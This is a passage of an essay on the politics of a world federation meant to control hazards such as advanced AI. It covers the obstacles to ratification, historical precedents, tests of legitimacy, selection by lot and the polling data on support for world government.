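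Each government would suspect the other of hiding a project, and the one that complied first would lose most if its suspicion was right. An inspector able to find a secret training run could probably also learn how a company trains its models or where an army keeps its best computers. The Baruch Plan failed partly for these reasons, even though only one country had nuclear weapons at the time.

Leaders who wanted to join would still need consent at home. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. A constitution that let a world court imprison Americans would probably also require amending the US Constitution, which 13 of the 50 states can block. China's leaders would have to accept a court and an elected assembly that the Communist Party did not control.

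Constitutions also take a long time to adopt. The Americans took two and a half years from the Annapolis Convention to their new government, and the EU took eight from its convention to the Treaty of Lisbon. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of progress at which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over eight years, it would fall by a factor of 6,561. The chips that inspectors had planned to rely on might no longer matter by the time they started work. And if one country had pulled far ahead by then, it would have even less reason to join.

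These reasons reinforce each other, because distrust lengthens negotiations and every month of delay gives the leader more to lose. Supporters of a federation answer that governments share the danger, that a shock could change their minds, that each may fear its rival's lead, or that a federation can start small.

### What might change their minds

Shared danger has sometimes produced worldwide agreement. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But manufacturers were developing substitutes, so governments gave up little. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute, and its owners expect to profit from it. Governments also give up more by joining a federation than by signing a treaty, and the political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that politicians form federations mainly to resist an outside enemy or to expand. A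 world federation would have no foreign enemy. An AI model beyond anyone's control might serve as one, but only if governments believed that it was not a rival's weapon. In 2026 the common danger was enough for a hotline between the United States and China, but Trump still opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

A shock can make governments act much faster. The UN Charter came into force less than four months after 50 countries signed it in June 1945. The US Senate, which had refused to join the League of Nations after the First World War, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten months. But in each case the great powers accepted only terms that left their own strength intact, and the UN Charter gave them a veto. Even after Covid-19 killed millions of people, the members of the World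 Health Organization took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they did so without the United States.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much smaller shock. It preceded a voluntary accord with American companies and talks between the two presidents, but no government gave foreign inspectors the right to enter a laboratory. A worse incident might lead to more, but waiting for one is dangerous, since it might kill a great many people or leave nobody able to respond. It might also be unclear who was to blame. The sensible preparation is to have a finished text ready, because frightened governments tend to adopt whatever proposal already exists.

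Fear of falling behind a rival can lead to agreement when the two sides are roughly equal. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and some of their missiles, after both had spent heavily for years without becoming safer. But in 1946 the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons and preferred to catch up. AI today looks more like 1946 if the United States really has five times as much compute as China, although China may be closer in the quality of its models. Americans who expect to win have little reason to stop, and Chinese leaders may suspect that any limit would lock in their disadvantage. Fear will help bring about an agreement only if the leader comes to doubt that it can stay ahead or control what it builds.

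Joining in stages has the best record. In 1951 six European countries put their coal and steel, the materials of war, under a common High Authority that could fine companies directly. Britain refused to take part, then joined the larger European Community in 1973 after seeing its members prosper. The Constitution for the Federation of Earth also provides for stages. TRANSCEND's *Transition to a Nonmilitary Earth Federation through the World Disarmament Agency* explains that a provisional government would first promote disarmament, and countries would not finish dismantling their armed forces until the final stage.

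Building a federation in stages takes time, however. More than 70 years after the coal and steel treaty, Europe is still not a federation. Members of the International Criminal Court have waited over 20 years for the great powers to join. A common authority for AI chips might start faster than a full federation, because it would need only one legal power and a few member countries that make or use most of the hardware. But the coal and steel community worked because its founders included France and West Germany, the two countries it was meant to keep from another war. For the same reason, a chip authority would need to include the United States and China.

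## Judging whether the federation would be legitimate

Even if the United States, China and enough other countries ratified a constitution, a critic could still ask why anyone should obey it. A government is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree with them. Legitimacy differs from popularity, because people can support a government that doesn't deserve it or resent a fair one. Surveys can measure only whether people accept a government, so judging its legitimacy also requires a way to decide whether they should.

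Some advocates justify a world government by the say people would have in its decisions, and others by the results they expect from it, such as peace (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024, *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*). Anyone judging the federation's legitimacy should ask about both. If the director of the Brazilian laboratory denied that the federation had any right to command her, five tests would help settle whether she was right.

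| Test | What it demands in practice | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Brazil's voters approved the finished text in a free vote | The government joined without asking them |
| Fair representation | Brazilians elect members whose votes count under a published rule | Many members take orders from governments nobody elected |
| Protection of rights | The director can see a judge, speak to the press and win compensation | Courts never rule against the federation |
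| Results | Inspectors find dangerous work and stop it | Dangerous work continues in places inspectors avoid |
| A chance to change course | Voters can replace the people who made the licensing rules | The same parties govern whatever voters do |

No constitution has everyone's consent. If 55% of Brazilians voted yes, the other 45% would still have to obey, and so would people born later. A right to leave would make a country's consent more real, but a government might leave to build something dangerous. The constitution could let a member leave after a second referendum but keep it under inspection for another ten years. During that time, the country would still have its votes on the hazards that inspectors were looking for.

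It would take a long time to tell whether the federation was preventing catastrophes. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% without a federation and 0.1% with it. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be 98% likely with the federation but still 82% likely without it, so they would be weak evidence that it worked. People could judge it better by how many illegal laboratories inspectors had found and how quickly they had closed them.

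The political scientist Samuel Huntington suggested a test of whether a new democracy can change course. The winners of the first election must later lose one and hand over power, and the party that replaces them must eventually do the same. With five-year terms, a world federation would need at least ten years to pass. This test seems the most important of the five, because voters who can replace their rulers have some hope of correcting the other failures.

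### Whether a world community has to come first

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought no constitution could pass such tests, because there was no world community for it to govern. In his 1949 essay *The Illusion of World Government*, he argued that people cannot create a government simply by deciding to have one, and that a government can do only a little to turn its subjects into a community. Police and courts can deal with a few lawbreakers, but most people have to obey willingly, out of loyalties that already exist. He did not think fear of nuclear war could replace those loyalties. He wrote that peoples had often united against a common enemy, but never because they feared each other.

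History only partly supports him. When Italy became one country in 1861, most of its inhabitants could not speak Italian, and schools, armies and railways created much of the national feeling afterwards. When India's constitution came into force in 1950, the country had more than a dozen major languages and had recently suffered religious massacres, yet it is still one country. But Italian and Indian leaders could draw on national movements that had existed for decades, and there is no comparable global movement.

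The strength of Niebuhr's objection also depends on what the government does. People may need much less trust in each other to accept a licensing system for dangerous pathogens than to pay heavy taxes for each other's pensions. His argument is therefore stronger against the Chicago committee's 19 powers than against a government that regulates only a short list of hazards, although even that government could imprison citizens of its member countries.

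The American political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that bodies above the state could be democratic. A larger political unit can deal with more problems, but each citizen has less influence over it. In a 1999 essay on international organisations, he pointed out that even in well-established democracies, voters have little control over foreign policy, because the issues are remote and few people follow them. He expected voters to have even less control over officials in a distant organisation. He did not want to abolish such organisations, but he thought people should stop calling them democratic and count the loss of democracy as a drawback.

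In a world assembly of 1,000 members, each would represent about 6 million adults, and listening to every one of them for a minute, without sleeping, would take more than 11 years. But national democracies have the same difficulty. India has about 3,700 times as many people as Iceland, and the world has fewer than six times as many as India. If democracy can work in a country of India's size, it is not obviously impossible for the whole world. Dahl was also writing about organisations that governments run, whereas a federation would have elections, parties and a press that reported on them. His point about attention is harder to answer, since people who do not follow their own country's foreign policy may not follow a federation's politics on DNA licensing either.

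Other critics argue that humanity is not a single people that can give consent. Kenyans who lose an election usually accept the result because they regard the winners as fellow Kenyans. They might not accept being outvoted by Indians and Americans, and without that acceptance the majority would simply be imposing its will on them. A referendum could not solve this, because someone would first have to decide whose votes to add together.

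That difficulty applies to existing countries too. Colonial officials drew Kenya's borders without asking anyone inside them, and Kenyans became one people largely by living under the same government. In *Global Democracy* (2008), the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that separate states cannot end war, global injustice or environmental damage, and that people therefore need a democratic world government with the final say. On this view, people have reason to decide together because they face the same dangers, even if they don't share an identity. That is persuasive for pandemics and runaway AI, which threaten everyone, but it does not show that people would accept being outvoted.

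Luis Cabrera, a political theorist, points out that a national community can fail its own members. In *The Humble Cosmopolitan* (2020), he describes Dalit activists in India who took complaints about caste discrimination to the UN over their government's objections. Democratic institutions above the state would give such people somewhere to press their claims. His argument shows why some people might want a second political community beyond the nation, but not whether majorities would.

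Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, a political scientist in London, argued in 2011 that countries have become democracies without the wealth or common culture that theorists often consider necessary, so the lack of these does not rule out a world democracy. Ghassim and Pauli also cite his work with Thomas Hale when they question the belief that people agree more with their compatriots than with foreigners. If Kenyan and Indian farmers want similar things, national blocs may matter less than critics expect. But a world federation would face many unfavourable conditions at once, and no country has faced all of them. Koenig-Archibugi leaves the question open in his introduction to a recent book, *The Universal Republic*, which examines whether a democratic world state is feasible as well as desirable.

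### Members that are not democracies

In *Union Now* (1939), the American journalist Clarence Streit proposed a federal union of 15 democracies, including the United States, Britain and France, which others could join later. *Planetary Federalism* (Pedersen, 2024) explains that he wanted the individual, not the state, to be the basic unit of government. A dictatorship could not join such a union on equal terms, because its people could not choose their representatives. But Streit did not apply this principle strictly, since his list included South Africa, where most people could not vote.

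A union of democracies would now leave out most of humanity. The 17 countries that Ghassim and Pauli surveyed contain just over half of the world's people. In the ratings they used, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classed eight of these countries as free, and those eight had only 16% of the group's population. Adding countries rated partly free, such as India and Indonesia, would raise the share to 58%. This would still exclude China, which has the second-largest known share of AI compute, and Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than any other country. Yet if they joined as full members, delegates chosen by their governments would help make laws for people who had elected their own delegates.

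Three campaigners for federation, Glen Martin, Manuel Galiñanes and Leo Klinkers, argue in *Why Federalism Cannot Exist without Democracy* (Transcend Media Service, 2025) that a federation rests on consent, that consent has meaning only in a democracy, and that federations without democratic roots collapse. But in one of their examples, the West Indies Federation, voters elected the parliament in 1958, and the federation still broke up after Jamaicans voted in 1961 to leave.

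The United States, by contrast, survived for generations with undemocratic members. Until 1965, several southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting, and their senators delayed civil rights laws for decades. A world federation that included dictatorships might therefore last, but the dictatorships' delegates would probably block any measure that threatened their governments.

Staged membership is meant to include non-democracies without letting them capture the federation. Martin and his colleagues would let them take part as observers or transitional members. The Provisional World Parliament adopted a similar rule in 2005, giving countries that are not yet democratic a transitional period to become so. The European Union requires countries to be democratic before they join, but Hungary joined in 2004 and by 2021 Freedom House rated it only partly free. The EU can suspend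 a member's vote only if every other member agrees that it has seriously and persistently broken the Union's basic principles, so a single ally can block the suspension. A world constitution should let a court suspend a member's elected seats if its elections stop being free.

Campaigners for direct election would instead have citizens, not governments, choose the representatives. *Towards Global Parliament* (Strauss and Falk, 2024) describes a freely elected parliament that 20 to 30 varied countries could start by treaty and that could at first only advise. Young World Federalists, a campaign group, suggest voluntary elections outside the UN, so that the parliament's legitimacy would grow with turnout. The British journalist George Monbiot proposed a parliament of 600 members, some representing districts that cross national borders. According to *Utopia*, a Times Higher Education review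 of his book, he wanted elections held without any help from governments and expected the members to rely on moral authority.

Such a parliament could begin soon, but low turnout would make it easy to capture. In a district with 9 million adults and 1% turnout, only 90,000 people would vote, so a group that brought out 46,000 would win the seat. A dictator could also arrest candidates or block the website. The parliament also could not get an inspector into a laboratory through moral authority alone.

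Staged membership therefore looks better for a body that makes binding laws, while voluntary elections could give parties practice in campaigning across borders. In a two-house legislature, every government could send delegates to one house, but a country could fill its seats in the popular house only after federal observers had confirmed that its elections were free. Under the Earth Constitution's plan for 1,000 popular seats, China's 172 would be empty at first, and a majority would be 415 of the remaining 828.

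The Chinese people would then live under laws that nobody they had elected could vote on. Their government might also refuse to join on those terms. The federation could offer it a treaty on mutual inspection instead, but China could withdraw from that at any time. As long as a catastrophe could start in any large country, there is a good case for inspecting as many as possible, even on terms that fail the test of fair representation. Such terms would be much harder to justify after the transition period.

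### Oligarchy and selection by lot

Even if elections were free everywhere, ordinary people might still have little power. In *Globalising Oligarchy?*, a December 2026 critique of the World Federalist Movement's claim to be democratic, Mark Evans warns that electing a world government would extend oligarchy (rule by a small group) to the whole planet. The general argument goes back to Aristotle, who associated elections with oligarchy and selection by lot with democracy. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot.

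The political scientist Hélène Landemore argues in *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* that elections favour people who are rich, well connected and hungry for power, and discourage those she calls "the shy". The philosopher Alexander Guerrero adds in *The lottocracy* (2014) that voters cannot hold representatives to account because they do not know what their representatives are doing or whether it is good for them. There is some evidence for this in the United States, where Larry Bartels found that senators responded to the views of richer constituents but not to those of the poorest third, even on the minimum wage (cited in Zakaras, *Lot and Democratic Representation*).

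A world election could make all of this worse. A district of 8.2 million people has about ten times the population of an American congressional district, so a candidate would need fame, a fortune or a party's money to become known. Global media companies and AI developers would have strong reasons to pay for campaigns. Spending limits and public funding would help, but members who had won under the old rules would set them.

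Waxman and McCulloch (2021) would replace elections with sortition, or selection by lot. An assembly chosen this way resembles the population more closely than an elected one. Out of 500 people drawn at random from the world, about 250 would be women and about 89 would come from India. A group with 1% of the world's population would have a 99% chance of getting at least one member. Larger assemblies also reflect majority opinion more reliably. If 45% of the world supported a proposal, a random assembly of 150 would have about a 9% chance of containing a majority for it, compared with about 1% for an assembly of 500.

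These figures assume that everyone chosen agrees to serve. For a British climate assembly in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. They could then balance the volunteers by age, region and opinion on climate change, but not by traits such as shyness that may keep people from volunteering. A world lottery would also have to reach people with no address, and protect those whose governments did not want them to take part.

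Members chosen by lot would depend on the staff who set the agenda, picked the experts and translated the documents, so power might move to those staff. Voters also could not punish the members. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book, objects that her plan would take the democracy out of democracy. If 500 new members served each year, an adult would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of ever serving over 60 years. Everyone else would have no regular say in who governed. In Project Save the World's *Episode 563 Next Global Governance*, the campaigner Metta Spencer suggested filling a UN parliamentary assembly by lot, and the other participants doubted that it would be effective or legitimate.

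Governments can also ignore such assemblies. France's climate convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals, and the government decided which ones to keep. Gauchebdo's *Sortition* (2021) claims that the government took up only 10% of them. Gauchebdo is a left-wing Swiss paper hostile to sortition, and the French government counted many more, including proposals it had weakened.

Selection by lot seems most useful where elected members have a conflict of interest. A panel of 500 people chosen by lot could limit campaign spending, draw district boundaries and set elected members' pay. Its decisions would take effect unless voters rejected them in a referendum. This would stop rich candidates from writing the election rules, though they would still have other advantages.

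### What people tell pollsters

In a 1951 US poll, taken while American soldiers were fighting in Korea under the UN flag, 49% supported and 36% opposed turning the UN into a world government able to control every country's armed forces, including America's. The question mentioned this one very large power but not how people would elect such a government.

Two American organisations, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and WorldPublicOpinion.org, asked about narrower changes in a 2006–2007 survey of 18 countries and the Palestinian territories. Majorities in most places supported a standing UN peacekeeping force and letting the UN investigate human rights abuses inside countries. That investigative power is closer to a federal inspector's than anything in the 1951 question, though people were judging a UN that their governments could still leave.

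Farsan Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera later studied which designs people prefer in *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022). Their survey covered Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, according to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a UN parliament. They varied the features of the designs to measure how much each one mattered. Many people wanted the UN to keep or increase its authority over members, and to give more control to bodies that represent citizens directly. But their preferences also depended on whether a reform would increase or reduce their own country's influence. The formula for allocating seats is therefore likely to affect support for the whole constitution.

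Ghassim and Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries on the idea of a world government itself. They surveyed Britain in March 2018, the same six countries in spring 2019 and ten more between May and October 2021. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of the proposal and answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The basic version had no details. In a democratic version, the government would represent people worldwide through "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". In another, it would have "the right and the power to deal with global issues", such as climate change, poverty and peace, and national governments would handle everything else. The table also includes versions that used Covid-19 as the example, tested only in 2021.

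| Proposed world government | Support if every country counts equally | Support if countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| For global issues only | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and for global issues only | 69% | 72% |
| For global issues such as Covid-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and for global issues such as Covid-19 | 72% | 74% |

The claim, repeated in 2026, that 72% of people support a world government probably comes from this study. The most likely source is the fourth row, where countries are weighted by population, though 72% also appears in the last row. Anyone who quotes the figure should add that it refers to a democratic government limited to global issues, and that the interviews are at least five years old.

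The weighted figure also depends mostly on India and China, which have two-thirds of the 17 countries' combined population. The researchers divided about 2,300 respondents in those two countries among four versions, so roughly 570 people account for most of the result. They were all members of online panels, who tend to be better educated and more urban than other people in their countries.

The United States was the only country where no version won a majority. Almost a third of American respondents skipped the question, compared with 1% or fewer in every other country except Britain, where the survey offered "don't know" as an answer. Support for a democratic government limited to global issues was about ten points lower in free countries than in the others, so some of the strongest support may be in places where people could not vote freely on joining. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people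 in less free countries may hope a world government would bring them more freedom.

In a 2023 poll for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, the research company YouGov asked people in 15 countries about a world parliament that would have seats in proportion to population and could pass binding laws "under certain circumstances". According to Global Governance Forum's *Public Support for a World Parliament is Surprisingly Strong and Widespread* (2023), an average of 60% were in favour and 22% against. Support was highest in Kenya, at 81%, and was 78% in India. In Britain, 41% were in favour and 37% against. Only the United States had more opponents (42%) than supporters (38%).

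The two recent studies used different questions but found the same main pattern in the nine countries both covered. Americans were less favourable to a world federation than others even when nobody was campaigning against it, and the federation cannot control AI without them.

### From a survey to a ratification vote

Supporting an idea in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. Ghassim and Pauli found 69% support for a democratic government limited to global issues, but 28 of those percentage points came from people who only "somewhat" supported it. If a campaign turned half of those people into opponents, support would fall to 55%, and if it turned two-thirds of them, the vote would be almost a tie. Many people may also see no urgent need for change. In *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim found that most people in the same 17 countries did not consider global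 governance highly undemocratic.

This does not mean that people give insincere answers. Fabre and colleagues tested for that in *Public International Redistribution in High Income Countries* (2025), using a global climate scheme that would cost rich countries money. In one test, a list experiment, some people see a list of policies that includes the scheme and others see the same list without it. Everyone reports only how many policies they support, so nobody has to admit to opposing the scheme. The difference between the two groups' averages shows how popular it is. The researchers found no sign that people in the United States and four western European countries had exaggerated their support to look good. Six in ten also preferred a political programme that included the scheme. But none of the respondents had heard months of advertising about what it would cost.

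Public support for a constitutional change can fall once there is a detailed text and a campaign. At the start of 2005, polls in France put support for the EU constitution at around 60%, but voters rejected it a few months later. In Australia, polls in the 1990s generally showed more people for a republic than against it. The 1999 referendum, however, proposed a president chosen by parliament. Some republicans wanted a direct election instead, and 55% of voters said no. Supporters of a world federation could split in the same way over whether to have a president or a council.

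Voters sometimes approve a large transfer of power. In 2003, nine countries held referendums on joining the European Union, and all voted yes. Their voters could see what existing members had gained, and most of the nine countries had been poor and under Soviet domination within living memory. The first countries to vote on a world federation would have no such example.

A drafter could get a better forecast by polling people on the actual text. Pollsters would tell respondents that a federal court could imprison their fellow citizens, show them how many seats their country would have, and give them the best arguments from both sides. They would need separate results for each country whose membership is essential, because each country would decide separately whether to ratify. If voters rejected the constitution, they might still accept it later. Swiss voters rejected UN membership by three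 to one in 1986, then approved it with 55% of the vote in 2002, after more years of observing the UN from outside.
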